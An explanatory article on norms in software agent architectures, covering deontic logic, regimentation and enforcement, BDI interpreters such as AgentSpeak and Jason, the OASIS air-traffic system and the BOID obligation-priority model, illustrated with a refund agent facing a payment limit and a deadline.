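# Norms in agent architectures: belief-desire-intention agents, event-condition-action rules and truth maintenance systems

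## Norms, agents and the three mechanisms

Norm-aware agent architectures are designs for software agents that store the agent's rules and the reasons for its decisions as data. The program consults this data while it runs, and a person can read it afterwards. The main ideas come from artificial intelligence, logic and database research, and most are decades older than the large language models (programs trained to generate text) that now answer customers, edit files and move money. A language model can usually explain fluently why it did something, but the explanation may not match what produced the action, so an auditor has reason to check the explanation against a written norm and a recorded reason.

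Belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures choose an agent's actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. Event-condition-action (ECA) rules respond to events as they occur. Truth maintenance systems (TMSs) record why a program holds each of its beliefs.

### Agents

The word "agent" has never had an agreed definition, as Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) acknowledged in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*. They offered one that many researchers would recognise, defining an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. A situated system takes input from its environment and can change it. The medical expert system MYCIN was not situated, because a human user fed it information and received its advice. An autonomous system acts without direct human intervention and controls its own actions and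 internal state. A thermostat is both situated and autonomous, but Jennings and colleagues do not count it as an agent because it lacks flexibility. It takes no initiative towards a goal and does not deal with other agents or people.

The word "agent" is used even more loosely for systems built on language models. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that some authors apply it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over the flow of execution. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about norms. A language model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses acts and calls tools, such as a payment function, to carry them out. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) finds that such agents react to their surroundings and pursue goals to some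 degree, but treats their autonomy as uncertain, since their behaviour depends on prompts and the same prompt can produce different responses. Because of this variability, a rule in a prompt influences what the model does but does not determine it.

A multi-agent system contains several agents that interact by cooperating, coordinating or negotiating. Much of the research on norms started from these systems, where a designer often controls only some of the agents and cannot program the rest to behave.

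### Norms, violations and norm instances

A norm is a rule stating what an agent must, must not or may do, which the agent may be able to break. An obligation states what the agent must do, a prohibition what it must not do, and a permission what it may do. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies these notions, usually starts from obligation and defines the other two from it. If O p stands for "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ for "not", the standard definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) come to this:

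- p is forbidden when O ¬p, that is, when there is an obligation that p not happen;
- p is permitted when ¬O ¬p, that is, when there is no such obligation.

A permission on this definition is the absence of an obligation to refrain. That is often enough, but it omits a distinction lawyers care about. Hansen and van der Torre (2008), in *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms*, draw on the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who separated weak permission (nothing forbids the act) from strong permission (nothing forbids it and a norm also covers it). Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate the difference with a story from Eugenio Bulygin. King Rex appoints a Minister who can issue commands but cannot alter the king's own. Rex permits hunting on Saturdays, and the Minister then prohibits hunting all week. The prohibition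 has no effect on Saturdays, because Rex's permission is itself a norm. If Rex had merely not prohibited hunting, the Minister's prohibition would have applied on Saturdays too.

Obligation also differs from necessity. If p is necessary, p is true, but O p can hold whether or not anyone does p. An agent violates a norm by failing to do what an obligation requires or by doing what a prohibition rules out. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) treats the possibility of violation as part of the concept of a norm, so a rule that nobody could conceivably break is not a norm.

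The same volume distinguishes two readings of the demand that a system represent its norms explicitly. On the weak reading, the norms need only appear in the system's specification. On the strong reading, they must be inside the agents and the running system in declarative form, as statements that a program can look up and reason with. The argument for the strong reading is that otherwise any software requirement counts as a norm and the word loses most of its meaning. A practical argument is that a hard-coded payment limit constrains the agent, but the program cannot report which norm applied to which payment.

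*BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, represents a general norm as four items: an obligation or prohibition, with any limits on its values; an activation condition; an expiry condition; and an identifier. When the activation condition becomes true for particular values, the program creates a norm instance, which applies the general norm to that case. The program drops the instance when the expiry condition becomes true. In one example, agents assisting emergency services during a flood are prohibited from evacuating people into an unsafe area. Each unsafe area produces its own instance, which ends when that area becomes safe again. Every instance also has its own identifier, linked to the general norm, so a log can record the exact case in which a violation happened.

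In this scheme, variables work differently in obligations than in prohibitions. An agent can fulfil an obligation with one suitable act, such as sending emergency services from any one of several nearby zones. A prohibition covers every value within its limits, so a single forbidden act violates it.

### The refund case

A shop uses an agent to handle claims for damaged goods. On Friday at 17:00 the agent receives a claim for a broken item costing 340 euros. The shop has given it two norms:

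- F1, a prohibition: the agent must not pay more than 200 euros on a claim without a manager's approval.
- O1, an obligation: the agent must answer a claim, by a payment or a refusal, within 48 hours.

The manager is away until Monday at 09:00. The 48 hours after the claim run out on Sunday at 17:00, 16 hours before anyone can approve a payment above the limit. Neither norm mentions the other or provides for the manager's absence.

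The claim brings an instance of each norm into force. The O1 instance begins when the claim arrives and has its own deadline. A second claim on Saturday morning would start a separate O1 instance, due on Monday morning. The F1 instance covers payments on this claim until a manager approves one.

Another question is whether the item was broken. The customer has sent a photo of the damage, and the courier has separately reported it. The photo later turns out to be reused from an older claim.

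### Regimentation and later enforcement

Writing F1 down does not decide what happens when the agent tries to pay the 340 euros. Grossi and colleagues call this the norm implementation problem, and they set it out with a simple model. The system is a collection of states, acts lead from one state to another, and some states carry the mark "violation". A norm then takes the form

pre → [a]viol

which reads: if the conditions *pre* hold, doing act *a* always leads to a violation state. For F1, *pre* is that the amount exceeds 200 euros and no manager has approved it, and *a* is the payment.

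Regimentation deletes every such step from the model, so that the violation state is out of reach. In a real shop that might be a payment service that rejects any unapproved transfer above 200 euros, whatever the agent requests. Enforcement leaves the step in place and responds after the violation, typically with a sanction, which *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes as a consequence meant to encourage future compliance. Railways use both. A ticket gate keeps people without tickets off the platform, while an inspector lets everyone board and fines those who have not paid. (Even the gate only approximates regimentation, as Andrighetto and colleagues point out, since a determined passenger can break it.)

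Prohibitions are far easier to regiment than obligations, because a barrier can stop an act but cannot bring one about. Andrighetto and colleagues make this point in general terms, and Grossi and colleagues give the example of a library book due back in two weeks: no lock or gate makes the borrower return it. O1 is the same sort of norm. Blocking payments would not get the claim answered by Sunday, and ruling out a violation would mean forcing the agent to act.

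Where a designer has the choice, regimentation makes the system more predictable and removes the need to catch violations, but it also makes the system rigid. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. A car that physically could not speed would prevent this. A designer who regiments a norm has to foresee such cases, and Grossi and colleagues count designers' limited foresight as a reason to prefer enforcement, at least where the enforcing authority is reliable. Regimenting every action is also often difficult or impossible, according to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015).

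Enforcing norms is also difficult, because someone has to detect violations and choose a sanction of the right size. An agent still gains by breaking the norm if the sanction is too mild, but a very harsh one can backfire, because an agent that has already incurred it has little left to lose by further violations. Sanctions also deter only agents whose choices respond to them, and software agents' choices may not. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) offers one answer for language model agents that compete for rewards under norms written into their prompts. Agents can report one another, and a removed agent receives zero reward from then on. The simplest version removes every agent that anyone reports, which seems to invite false accusations, and the paper also presents more robust versions. Its formal set-up assumes an oracle, a function that correctly judges whether an agent's transcript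 violates the norms. A shop has no such oracle and would have to build a detector, which would make mistakes.

Grossi and colleagues add an option between the two, which they call retarded preconditions. The system lets the act happen, checks it afterwards and undoes it if it broke the norm. Suppose a norm forbids throwing a six. Strict regimentation would have to ban throwing the die, while a delayed check allows the throw and undoes it only if a six comes up. This works better for a database entry than for money that has already reached a customer's account.

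### What the three mechanisms take in and put out

When an event occurs, such as a new observation or a new goal, a BDI agent consults its beliefs and its plan library, a stock of ready-made plans. A belief here is an entry in a data store, and it may be wrong. The agent then forms intentions, which are plans it has committed to, and acts by working through their steps over time. The approach goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. In the refund case, the claim's arrival is an event, the library might contain plans for paying, refusing and consulting the manager, and the output is the agent's next act. Norms can be a further input to the choice among plans.

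An event-condition-action (ECA) rule triggers an action when a specified event occurs, provided a condition holds. A rule engine takes in a stream of events and the data needed to test conditions, and it outputs actions such as database updates, messages or calls to other programs. The form comes from active databases, which react to changes in their own contents. An action can be an event that fires another rule. The rules need no goals or plans. The event may also be an act that an agent has proposed, in which case the rule can serve as a guard, a check outside the agent's model that tests the act before it takes effect.

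A truth maintenance system works beside a reasoner, the part of the program that draws conclusions, and does not itself act in the world. It takes in the reasoner's conclusions with their justifications, which are recorded reasons stated in terms of other beliefs, and returns each belief's current standing with the reasons that support it. Jon Doyle developed an early and influential version at MIT in the late 1970s. He called a belief "in" when at least one of its justifications is valid, and "out" otherwise. These terms do not mean true and false. For example, a program could properly have held the belief that the customer's photo was genuine as "in" until somebody found the older claim.

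All three mechanisms use something that looks like an if-then rule, which makes them easy to confuse, but they serve different purposes. A BDI agent decides what to do, given its goals and whatever else it is already doing. An ECA rule specifies what to do when a particular event occurs, and a TMS determines what to believe and why. For the refund claim, the BDI agent decides how to handle the claim over the weekend, ECA rules specify how to respond when a payment request or a deadline comes up, and the TMS determines what to believe about the damage once the photo is discredited.

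Because the mechanisms address different questions, a designer can combine them, using the output of one as input to another. A TMS can maintain the beliefs from which a BDI agent chooses its plans. A change in those beliefs is an event that can trigger a plan or fire a rule. An ECA guard can then check the payment proposed in the chosen plan. A language model can do part of this work, such as interpreting the customer's message or suggesting a plan.

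Placing these components around a language model does not make the model itself readable. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that the classic definition of a normative multi-agent system assumes that someone designed the mechanism into the agents, whereas researchers may not know the mechanisms at work in a language model. The explicit norms and reasons are then in the components around the model, which have to be consistent with one another. If the planner looks up the manager's approval in its own beliefs while the guard looks it up in the payment database, they can apply norm F1 to the same claim and reach opposite results.

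## How a BDI agent chooses what to do

### Why intentions have a store of their own

A BDI agent stores intentions as well as beliefs and desires. A program could choose its acts without intentions, by working out at every moment which act best serves its desires, but BDI designers added them because of an argument in the philosophy of action. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued, against a common view, that intending to do something is more than having the right desires and beliefs about it. People plan ahead, and sometimes they settle on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. For example, a traveller might choose the earlier of two trains that suit her equally well. She then packs for that train and tells a friend when to meet it, although none of her previous desires or beliefs favoured it.

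Intentions, unlike desires, also have to be consistent with each other. Bratman could rationally want to play basketball and finish a paper today, even knowing that he could not do both. Intending both would be irrational, because intentions are meant to coordinate what he does over time.

Some philosophers, including Velleman and Ridge, reply that an intention may still be a combination of beliefs and desires. For instance, the traveller now believes that she will take the earlier train. Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that this dispute matters little to a designer. If intentions and desires play different roles in the program, that is reason enough to store them separately, whatever intentions consist of.

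The main role of intentions is to save time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, start from the fact that deliberation takes time, during which the world may change. In their design, which later papers call IRMA, an adopted plan limits deliberation by giving the agent a definite problem to solve, such as how to reach a meeting by one o'clock, and by screening out options that conflict with the plan. A quick compatibility filter screens the options, but it can let through a conflicting one or block a compatible one. The filter override lists the conditions under which the agent should consider a conflicting option after all.

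Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe the same problem in engineering terms. An agent that followed decision theory would recompute its best option after every change, which may take too long. An ordinary program, once started, runs to the end even if its task has stopped making sense. An agent with a stored intention falls between the two, keeping to its choice and reconsidering only after a significant change.

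### One cycle of the interpreter

The interpreter is the loop that runs a BDI agent. In Rao and Georgeff's abstract version, each pass generates options from the waiting events, deliberates, adds the chosen options to the intentions and executes a step. It then collects new events and drops any intentions that have succeeded or become impossible. Nobody could run this version as it stands, because it assumes the agent has drawn every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no program can compute in general.

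The practical version comes from the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), one of the first BDI systems. PRS replaces open-ended reasoning with a plan library and restricts beliefs to plain facts about the present, with no "or" and no "if". For example, it can store that an item is damaged, but not that either the courier or the customer damaged it. In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small language that reduces PRS to its essentials. The Jason platform runs an extended version of AgentSpeak(L).

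Two plans for the refund agent could look like this in AgentSpeak notation:

```
@pay_now
+claim(C, A) : damaged(C) & A <= 200
   <- pay(C, A).

@ask_first
+claim(C, A) : damaged(C)
   <- ask_manager(C);
      !approval(C);
      pay(C, A).
```

The text before the colon is the trigger, here the arrival of a claim C for amount A. The context condition follows the colon, and the steps follow the arrow. An exclamation mark means that the step is a subgoal, so the interpreter has to find another plan for it. A third plan, not shown, would pursue approval(C) by waiting for the manager's reply.

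On Friday at 17:00 the claim for 340 euros arrives, with the identifier c17, and the agent runs one cycle:

1. It perceives two new facts, claim(c17, 340) and damaged(c17).
2. It adds both to its beliefs. Each addition produces an event, which the interpreter marks as external because it did not arise from an existing intention.
3. It selects one event, the arrival of the claim.
4. It looks for relevant plans, meaning plans whose trigger matches the event. Both match, with C = c17 and A = 340.
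5. It tests their context conditions. The first plan fails, since 340 is more than 200, and the second passes.
6. It selects one of the applicable plans. Only ask_first is left.
7. It puts that plan on a new intention stack.
8. It selects an intention and executes one step, which sends the request to the manager.

In a later cycle the agent reaches the subgoal approval(c17). This produces an internal event, and the interpreter pushes the plan for obtaining approval onto the same stack, above ask_first. When that plan finishes, the interpreter removes it and resumes ask_first.

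A programmer can supply the functions that select the event, the plan and the intention. By default, Jason handles events in order of arrival, takes the first applicable plan in the program text and gives each intention a turn. The order of events can change the outcome. If the agent had handled the claim before learning of the damage, neither plan would have been applicable. Jason would by default have discarded the event, and the customer would have received no answer.

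The loop also lacks IRMA's compatibility filter. It adds a new intention without checking it against the existing ones, so a customer who submits the same claim twice could be paid twice.

The agent complies with F1, the prohibition on unapproved payments above 200 euros, but F1 appears nowhere in the program. Compliance comes from the test `A <= 200` in one plan and the order of the steps in the other. If the shop raises the limit, a programmer has to find every plan that makes a payment. If someone adds a plan for goodwill payments without the test, the interpreter will execute it. Neither plan implements O1, the obligation to answer within 48 hours, so the agent will wait for the manager until Monday morning, miss Sunday's deadline and have no data from which to report a violation. Among later architectures, BOID treats obligations as an attitude alongside beliefs and desires, and ν-BDI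 weighs explicit norms when choosing plans.

### Keeping and dropping intentions

A commitment strategy determines when an agent gives up an intention. Rao and Georgeff describe three, and leave the choice to whoever builds the application:

- A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments.
- A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops intentions accordingly.
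- An open-minded agent also drops intentions when its desires change.

If the customer withdraws the claim, the agent no longer desires to settle it. An open-minded agent would then stop, while a single-minded one could keep working towards the payment.

The reused photo is a harder case. Rao and Georgeff give the example of a single-minded scheduling agent that abandons a landing order only if it believes that all the aircraft have landed or no longer believes that the next one can arrive on time. An agent that held a refund intention on similar terms would keep it after discovering that the photo was reused, because the payment would still be possible. The plain AgentSpeak loop has the same weakness for a simpler reason. It tests a plan's context condition only when it selects the plan. If the agent deletes damaged(c17) on Saturday and the manager, unaware of this, approves the claim on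 Monday, the agent's next step is still to pay. To prevent this, the programmer has to repeat the test for damage just before the payment.

Deciding when to reopen a question is difficult in general. Cariani separates reconsidering an intention from revising it, since an agent may think again and keep its plan. The test for whether to reconsider must take less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time, but a test that simple will predict the result of deliberation imperfectly. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option looks valuable enough on some dimension that the agent can assess with almost no effort. For the refund agent, the hours left before the deadline would be such a dimension. On Sunday afternoon, a clock check could prompt the agent to reopen its decision to wait and weigh a refusal against a late payment.

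Sometimes an intention ends because a step fails. In Jason, when a plan for a subgoal fails, the interpreter generates an event that can trigger a recovery plan. If the manager rejects the claim and approval(c17) fails, a recovery plan could send the customer a refusal. Without a recovery plan, the failure passes down the stack, and the interpreter eventually discards the whole intention. No money leaves the account, which satisfies F1, but the customer still has no answer.

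### What the interpreter stores

While claim c17 is open, an auditor who inspects the agent's memory can find the plan ask_first, the event that triggered it, the values of C and A and the remaining steps. This is more than a log of payments would provide, because it connects the act to a procedure that somebody wrote and can read. But the interpreter removes finished plans from the stack, so the shop has to log them separately if it wants an audit record.

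A full log of plans and triggers would still omit the reason for preferring one plan to another. For the 340-euro claim, an auditor with a copy of Friday's beliefs and plan library could reconstruct the choice by retesting the context conditions. A claim for 150 euros would make both plans applicable, and Jason would choose pay_now only because it comes first in the file. The programmer may have had a good reason for that order, but the interpreter has no record of it. PRS can do somewhat better because it allows metalevel plans, which are plans for choosing among other plans. These are stored with the agent's other intentions, so a log could include the method of choice if a programmer had written one.

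The agent also lacks a record of what supports its beliefs. The photo and the courier's report both support damaged(c17), but the agent needs only one entry to satisfy the context condition. Jason can tag a belief with its source, such as perception or a message from a particular agent, but the tag does not record which other beliefs a conclusion rests on. When the photo is discredited, the interpreter cannot determine whether the courier's report is enough to keep the belief.

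### OASIS at Sydney airport

*The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes one of the larger early applications of BDI agents. OASIS advised the flow director at Sydney airport, the controller who arranges arriving aircraft into a landing order and tells pilots how to keep to it. Up to 60 aircraft an hour could land there in good weather. Each arriving aircraft had its own software agent, and five other agents handled coordination, sequencing, wind estimates, separation checks and the user interface.

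One PRS plan in the system begins when an aircraft reaches a checkpoint. The plan's context condition looks up the estimated arrival time and how far the actual time may differ from it. The plan subtracts the estimated time from the actual one and, if the difference is over the limit, sets the goal of constructing a new plan. In a worked example, an aircraft that had slowed to 280 knots passes a radio beacon one minute late. Its agent restores the normal descent speed of 300 knots, which gets the aircraft to the runway at its assigned time.

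OASIS's designers built the norms it had to respect into its components. The part that planned trajectories had to allow for noise rules and curfews, and a separate agent checked proposed instructions against the legal separation between aircraft. A human flow director made the final choice. To delay an aircraft by six minutes, for example, OASIS might offer a lower speed or a holding pattern. The director's reason for preferring one could therefore lie entirely outside the software.

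In 1992 OASIS ran in simulation, on realistic peak traffic of 65 arrivals over three and a half hours. By the time of Rao and Georgeff's paper, it was receiving live radar data in trials at Sydney and running up to seventy or eighty agents at once. An undated project description, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, says the system could handle more than a hundred aircraft agents and reports that the prototype successfully completed operational tests in April 1995. It gives no figures for the delay saved or how often controllers took the advice, so the tests are better evidence that the architecture could keep up with live traffic than that it improved traffic flow. The developers expected to release a commercial version, HORIZON, in late 1997. Flight International later reported that Sydney was sequencing arrivals with another tool, Maestro. Ljungberg and Lucas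 had described an early form of Maestro as a conventional program.

PRS and its successor dMARS also supported space shuttle diagnosis, telecommunications management and models of air combat. Rao and Georgeff report, as developers, that replacing Fortran rules with plans in one air-combat simulator cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. Their account fits the design, since a programmer can add a plan without rewriting the others. Air-combat modelling remained a market for BDI software. *AOS drives AI innovation* (Levick, 2023) traces the company AOS from this work to JACK, a commercial BDI platform released in 1997.

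### Interruptions inside a goal

The two refund plans share a weakness with much BDI code. A new belief triggers them, so the resulting intention has no explicit goal. A person can guess that the agent is trying to answer the claim, but the program doesn't record that goal. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model in which every plan serves a stated goal, and reactions to outside events are rules inside the plan for that goal.

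A refund plan of this kind would have the goal answered(C). One of its rules could react to the manager's reply, and another to a warning that the deadline is two hours away, perhaps by sending a refusal. The interpreter checks each new belief event against the rules in every current intention and runs a matching rule if there is one. It ignores these rules once the agent no longer has the goal. The plan can also have a goal condition, which the interpreter checks in every cycle. If a colleague has already answered the customer by phone and the agent learns of it, the interpreter drops the goal and everything stacked above it, including the payment.

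Bordini and colleagues built the model into Jason and a second platform, ASTRA. They tested it with a bidding protocol in which one agent invites eleven others to bid for a task, waits until all have replied or four seconds have passed, and then awards the contract. As the number of simultaneous negotiations grew, the running time of the extended Jason rose linearly and stayed below that of ordinary Jason. One reason is that the ordinary agent kept considering plans for handling replies before it had finished sending the invitations. The extended ASTRA was also faster than the original. Bordini and colleagues caution that the speed gain in Jason may be specific to this application, and they consider the explicit link between a reaction and its goal more important.

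That link is the main gain for an auditor, who can then see from the running program which goal a reaction served. The nesting also gives the rules some protection, because rules inside a goal's plan take precedence over plans elsewhere, so code added later cannot override them. A deadline rule inside answered(C) would be safe from accidental replacement, but it would still be a hand-written condition and would not affect plans for other goals.

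### Plans written in advance

IRMA includes a component that reasons from ends to means and proposes ways to complete a partial plan. PRS and AgentSpeak look up a ready-made plan instead, which is fast and easy to inspect but limits the agent to situations a programmer foresaw. The refund agent has no plan for when the manager is absent, and it cannot devise one, such as asking a deputy.

Most interpreters also have no model of an action's effects. To the refund agent, ask_manager is just the name of a procedure to call. Nothing in the library records that a request sent on Friday evening will go unanswered until Monday, or that a refusal would fulfil O1. The agent therefore cannot compare the two courses of action on Friday and see that one leads to a violation. CANPlan, a later BDI language, adds look-ahead planning, but a programmer has to describe the effects of each action, and the agent's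 predictions are only as good as those descriptions.

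## Obligations beside beliefs, intentions and desires: the BOID architecture

The AgentSpeak refund agent keeps to F1 only because its plans have the payment limit built in. To weigh a norm against its other reasons for acting, an agent has to store the norm separately and settle conflicts between them. BOID, short for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, is an early design that does both.

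### Why obligations became a fourth attitude

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, call obligations the most controversial of their four components. One objection is that software has no use for explicit norms, since a correct program already does what it should. They reply, following Frank Dignum, that an autonomous agent can violate its obligations, typically because it has a stronger desire to do something else. It may also have to drop one obligation to meet another. A program with its norms built in as fixed behaviour cannot represent either situation.

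The BOID architecture separates obligations from desires because desires are the agent's own motives, while obligations come from outside. The separation also lets a designer decide which should prevail when the two conflict. With four attitudes there are fifteen kinds of conflict, one for each way of choosing one or more of the four. For example, someone who would like a nap but intends to catch a plane has a conflict between a desire and an intention, and a smoker whose office is in a non-smoking area has one between a desire and an obligation.

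BOID also changes where goals come from. Dastani and van der Torre (2002) point out in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* that the interpreter in the Procedural Reasoning System selects among existing goals. A BOID agent instead works out its goals from its four attitudes and passes them to a separate planner.

### Default rules and extensions

Each attitude in BOID consists of default rules. Under a default rule, written a ↪ b, a program concludes b if a holds and nothing so far contradicts b. For example, given the rule "birds fly" and the fact that Tweety is a bird, the program concludes that Tweety flies, unless its facts already include that Tweety cannot fly. In ordinary logical deduction, by contrast, adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

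Default rules can conflict. In an example from Broersen and colleagues, a father has reason to believe that the porch light is off, because he asked his daughter to turn it off, and reason to believe it is on, because it was on when he last looked. Whichever rule he applies first blocks the other. This gives two possible sets of conclusions, called extensions, each internally consistent.

Thomason, in *Desires and Defaults* (2000), had already used default rules for desires as well as beliefs. BOID extends the idea to obligations and intentions. A letter on each rule shows how to read it: with *b* the agent believes the conclusion, with *o* it ought to bring the conclusion about, and *i* and *d* mark intentions and desires. A priority function gives every rule a whole number. Dastani and van der Torre apply the highest number first (the 2001 paper applies the lowest), and their procedure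 runs as follows:

1. Start with one set, containing the agent's observations. No rule can override these.
2. For each set, find the applicable rules. A rule is applicable if its condition follows from the set and its conclusion neither follows from the set already nor contradicts it.
3. Keep only the applicable rules with the highest priority.
4. If one rule remains, add its conclusion to the set. If several remain, make a separate copy of the set for each and add one conclusion to each copy.
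5. Repeat from step 2 until no set changes.

The sets left at the end are the extensions, and each is a candidate set of goals.

### The conference example

Dastani and van der Torre illustrate the procedure with an agent that intends to go to a conference in Washington. If it goes, it has an obligation to take a cheap room and a desire to stay near the conference site. It believes that no room is both cheap and close. That makes five rules, where ⊤ stands for a condition that always holds:

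| Rule | Attitude | Social agent | Selfish agent | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go ∧ cheap ↪ ¬close | belief | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| go ∧ close ↪ ¬cheap | belief | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ⊤ ↪ go | intention | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| go ↪ cheap | obligation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| go ↪ close | desire | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(The numbers printed in the paper put the desire above the obligation and the intention last, which contradicts its description of the agent as social. The table follows the description.)

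The social agent starts with no observations. Both belief rules depend on conclusions it has not yet reached, so only the intention is applicable, and the set becomes {go}. The obligation and the desire are now both applicable. The obligation has the higher priority, so the set becomes {go, cheap}. The first belief rule is now applicable too, and its priority of 5 puts it ahead of the desire, so the set becomes {go, cheap, ¬close}. The desire's conclusion now contradicts the set, so the procedure stops, and the agent will take a cheap room some way from the site.

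Swapping the two lowest priorities changes the outcome, even though the five rules stay the same. Starting from {go}, the selfish agent applies its desire first and gets {go, close}. The second belief rule then adds ¬cheap, which blocks the obligation.

If the obligation and the desire have equal priority, step 4 makes two copies of {go}. One grows into the social agent's set and the other into the selfish agent's, and another mechanism has to choose between them.

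### Agent types

An agent type, in Dastani and van der Torre's classification, is a constraint on the priority function. The simplest constraints place every rule of one attitude above every rule of another. Four attitudes form 12 ordered pairs, which gives 12 primitive types. A complete order of the four combines several of these constraints, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such orders. Beliefs come first in six of them. Researchers name an order by its initials, so the social agent above is a BIOD agent. The main types are:

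- **Realistic:** beliefs outrank obligations, intentions and desires.
- **Stable:** intentions outrank desires. The 2001 paper requires them to outrank obligations too.
- **Social:** obligations outrank desires. A selfish agent has the reverse order.

Realism prevents wishful thinking. If the conference agent ranked its beliefs last, it would add both "cheap" and "close" before consulting them, and would then look for a room it believes does not exist.

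A BIOD agent is classed as "social", but its earlier intentions outrank its obligations. Suppose the refund agent formed an intention to pay 340 euros when the shop's limit was 500, and the shop lowered the limit to 200 before the money left. A BIOD agent would still pay, unless something made it reconsider. A BOID or BODI agent would not, because it ranks obligations directly after beliefs. Broersen and colleagues call such agents "super-social". A designer who wants norms to override existing commitments needs this stronger type.

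### The refund claim in BOID

The refund case needs four rules, if the agent has a desire to satisfy customers by paying them:

```
o:  claim                    ↪ answered
o:  over_limit ∧ ¬approved   ↪ ¬paid
d:  claim                    ↪ paid
b:  answered ∧ ¬paid         ↪ refused
```

The first rule represents O1, the duty to answer, and the second represents F1. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) acknowledge in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* that BOID has no separate form for prohibitions or permissions. F1 therefore has to appear as an obligation not to pay. A strong permission, like King Rex's permission to hunt on Saturdays, has no direct equivalent.

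The agent observes a claim that is over the limit and has no approval. A realistic social agent applies both obligations, concludes that it must refuse and never reaches its desire to pay. A realistic selfish agent adds "paid" first, which blocks F1. It still answers the customer, but it violates the prohibition.

An auditor with the rules and the final set could detect that violation. The selfish agent's set contains both F1's condition and the opposite of F1's conclusion, so the agent had the norm, the norm applied and the agent overrode it. The auditor could tell from the priorities which attitude took precedence.

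The social agent's refusal is still a poor decision. The rules contain no times, so the agent reaches the same result on Friday evening as it would a minute before Sunday's deadline. They give it no reason to wait in case the manager replies on Saturday.

### What ties cost

Equal priorities spare the designer from ranking every pair of rules, but they can produce a great many extensions. Each tie between two conflicting rules doubles the number of sets, provided the ties are independent of one another. With n such ties there are 2ⁿ candidate goal sets: 4 for two ties, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. (Tied rules that do not conflict add nothing, since the agent ends with the same set whichever it applies first.)

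Settling each conflict as it arises would avoid this, but BOID works out the consequences of each option in full and compares complete sets. Broersen and colleagues explain why with a case from earlier work by Dignum and others. Al has promised a task to Bob and an incompatible one to Chris, and a norm requires him to tell Bob if he is not going to do Bob's task. The duty arises only once he decides against Bob's task, but it may affect which task he should choose. If failing to tell Bob would badly damage Al's reputation, he needs to know that before deciding.

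Dastani and van der Torre accept that an agent will calculate only as many sets as its resources allow, so it may never generate the best one. The 2001 paper lists several methods for choosing among the sets the agent does generate, such as picking at random, preferring sets with more desires or taking the one that overlaps most with the others. It says that all have drawbacks and leaves the question to further research. If the agent chooses at random, even a complete log will contain no reason for the choice.

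Broersen and colleagues built a prototype in Prolog and used it to check that the agent types behaved as expected on small examples. They report no running times. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) contrasts BOID with ν-BDI, whose designers paid much more attention to computational efficiency. A working system would also need bookkeeping like that of a truth maintenance system, because an agent that retracts an intention has to retract whatever it derived from that intention.

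### Is a fixed order too crude?

Few people always put obligations before desires, or desires before obligations. Someone might skip a dull meeting for a concert but never miss a court date for one. Dastani and van der Torre anticipate this objection and reply that a designer can divide an attitude into parts, such as serious and minor obligations, and rank the parts separately. This works, but agent types lose much of the simplicity that made them attractive. Splitting both obligations and desires in two leaves six components, which have 720 complete orders.

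Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg raise a more basic objection to fixed hierarchies in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*. They treat desires, obligations to particular individuals and the norms of a society as three rankings of the possible outcomes, which the agent has to merge into one. Arrow's theorem in social choice theory shows that no general method of merging rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that no single ranking should dictate the result, and a fixed hierarchy violates it. Converting everything to a common numerical scale would let a very strong desire outweigh a trivial obligation. But the weights would then be the same in every situation, even though gaining ten dollars matters less to someone whose income has risen.

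They suggest a simple alternative for choices between two options, which is to take the one that at least two of the three sources favour. With more than two options there may be no majority, as in their own example. A software agent has ordered a book from Amazon for $40, won an eBay auction for the same book at $35 and committed itself to buying it through a broker for $28. Its owner wants one copy and can spend $50 in total. The penalties for breaking each obligation favour paying Amazon, which charges a $10 cancellation fee. A norm that public commitments come first favours eBay, and the desire to spend little favours the broker. The agent therefore has to fall back on a fixed order or compare the consequences in detail.

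Two of BOID's designers later helped to make the order depend on circumstances. Dastani, Governatori and colleagues, in *Contextual Deliberation of Cognitive Agents in Defeasible Logic*, add meta-rules, whose conclusions are rules. A designer can use these to specify that a social agent becomes selfish when it runs short of resources. The researchers say that the computing time of a logic for this purpose must grow no faster than the number of rules, but they leave the formal analysis of their own logic to later work. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, instead let a human controller switch an agent from a norm-abiding mode to a riskier one, for example during an urgent rescue. This helps an audit because a particular person made the change at a particular time.

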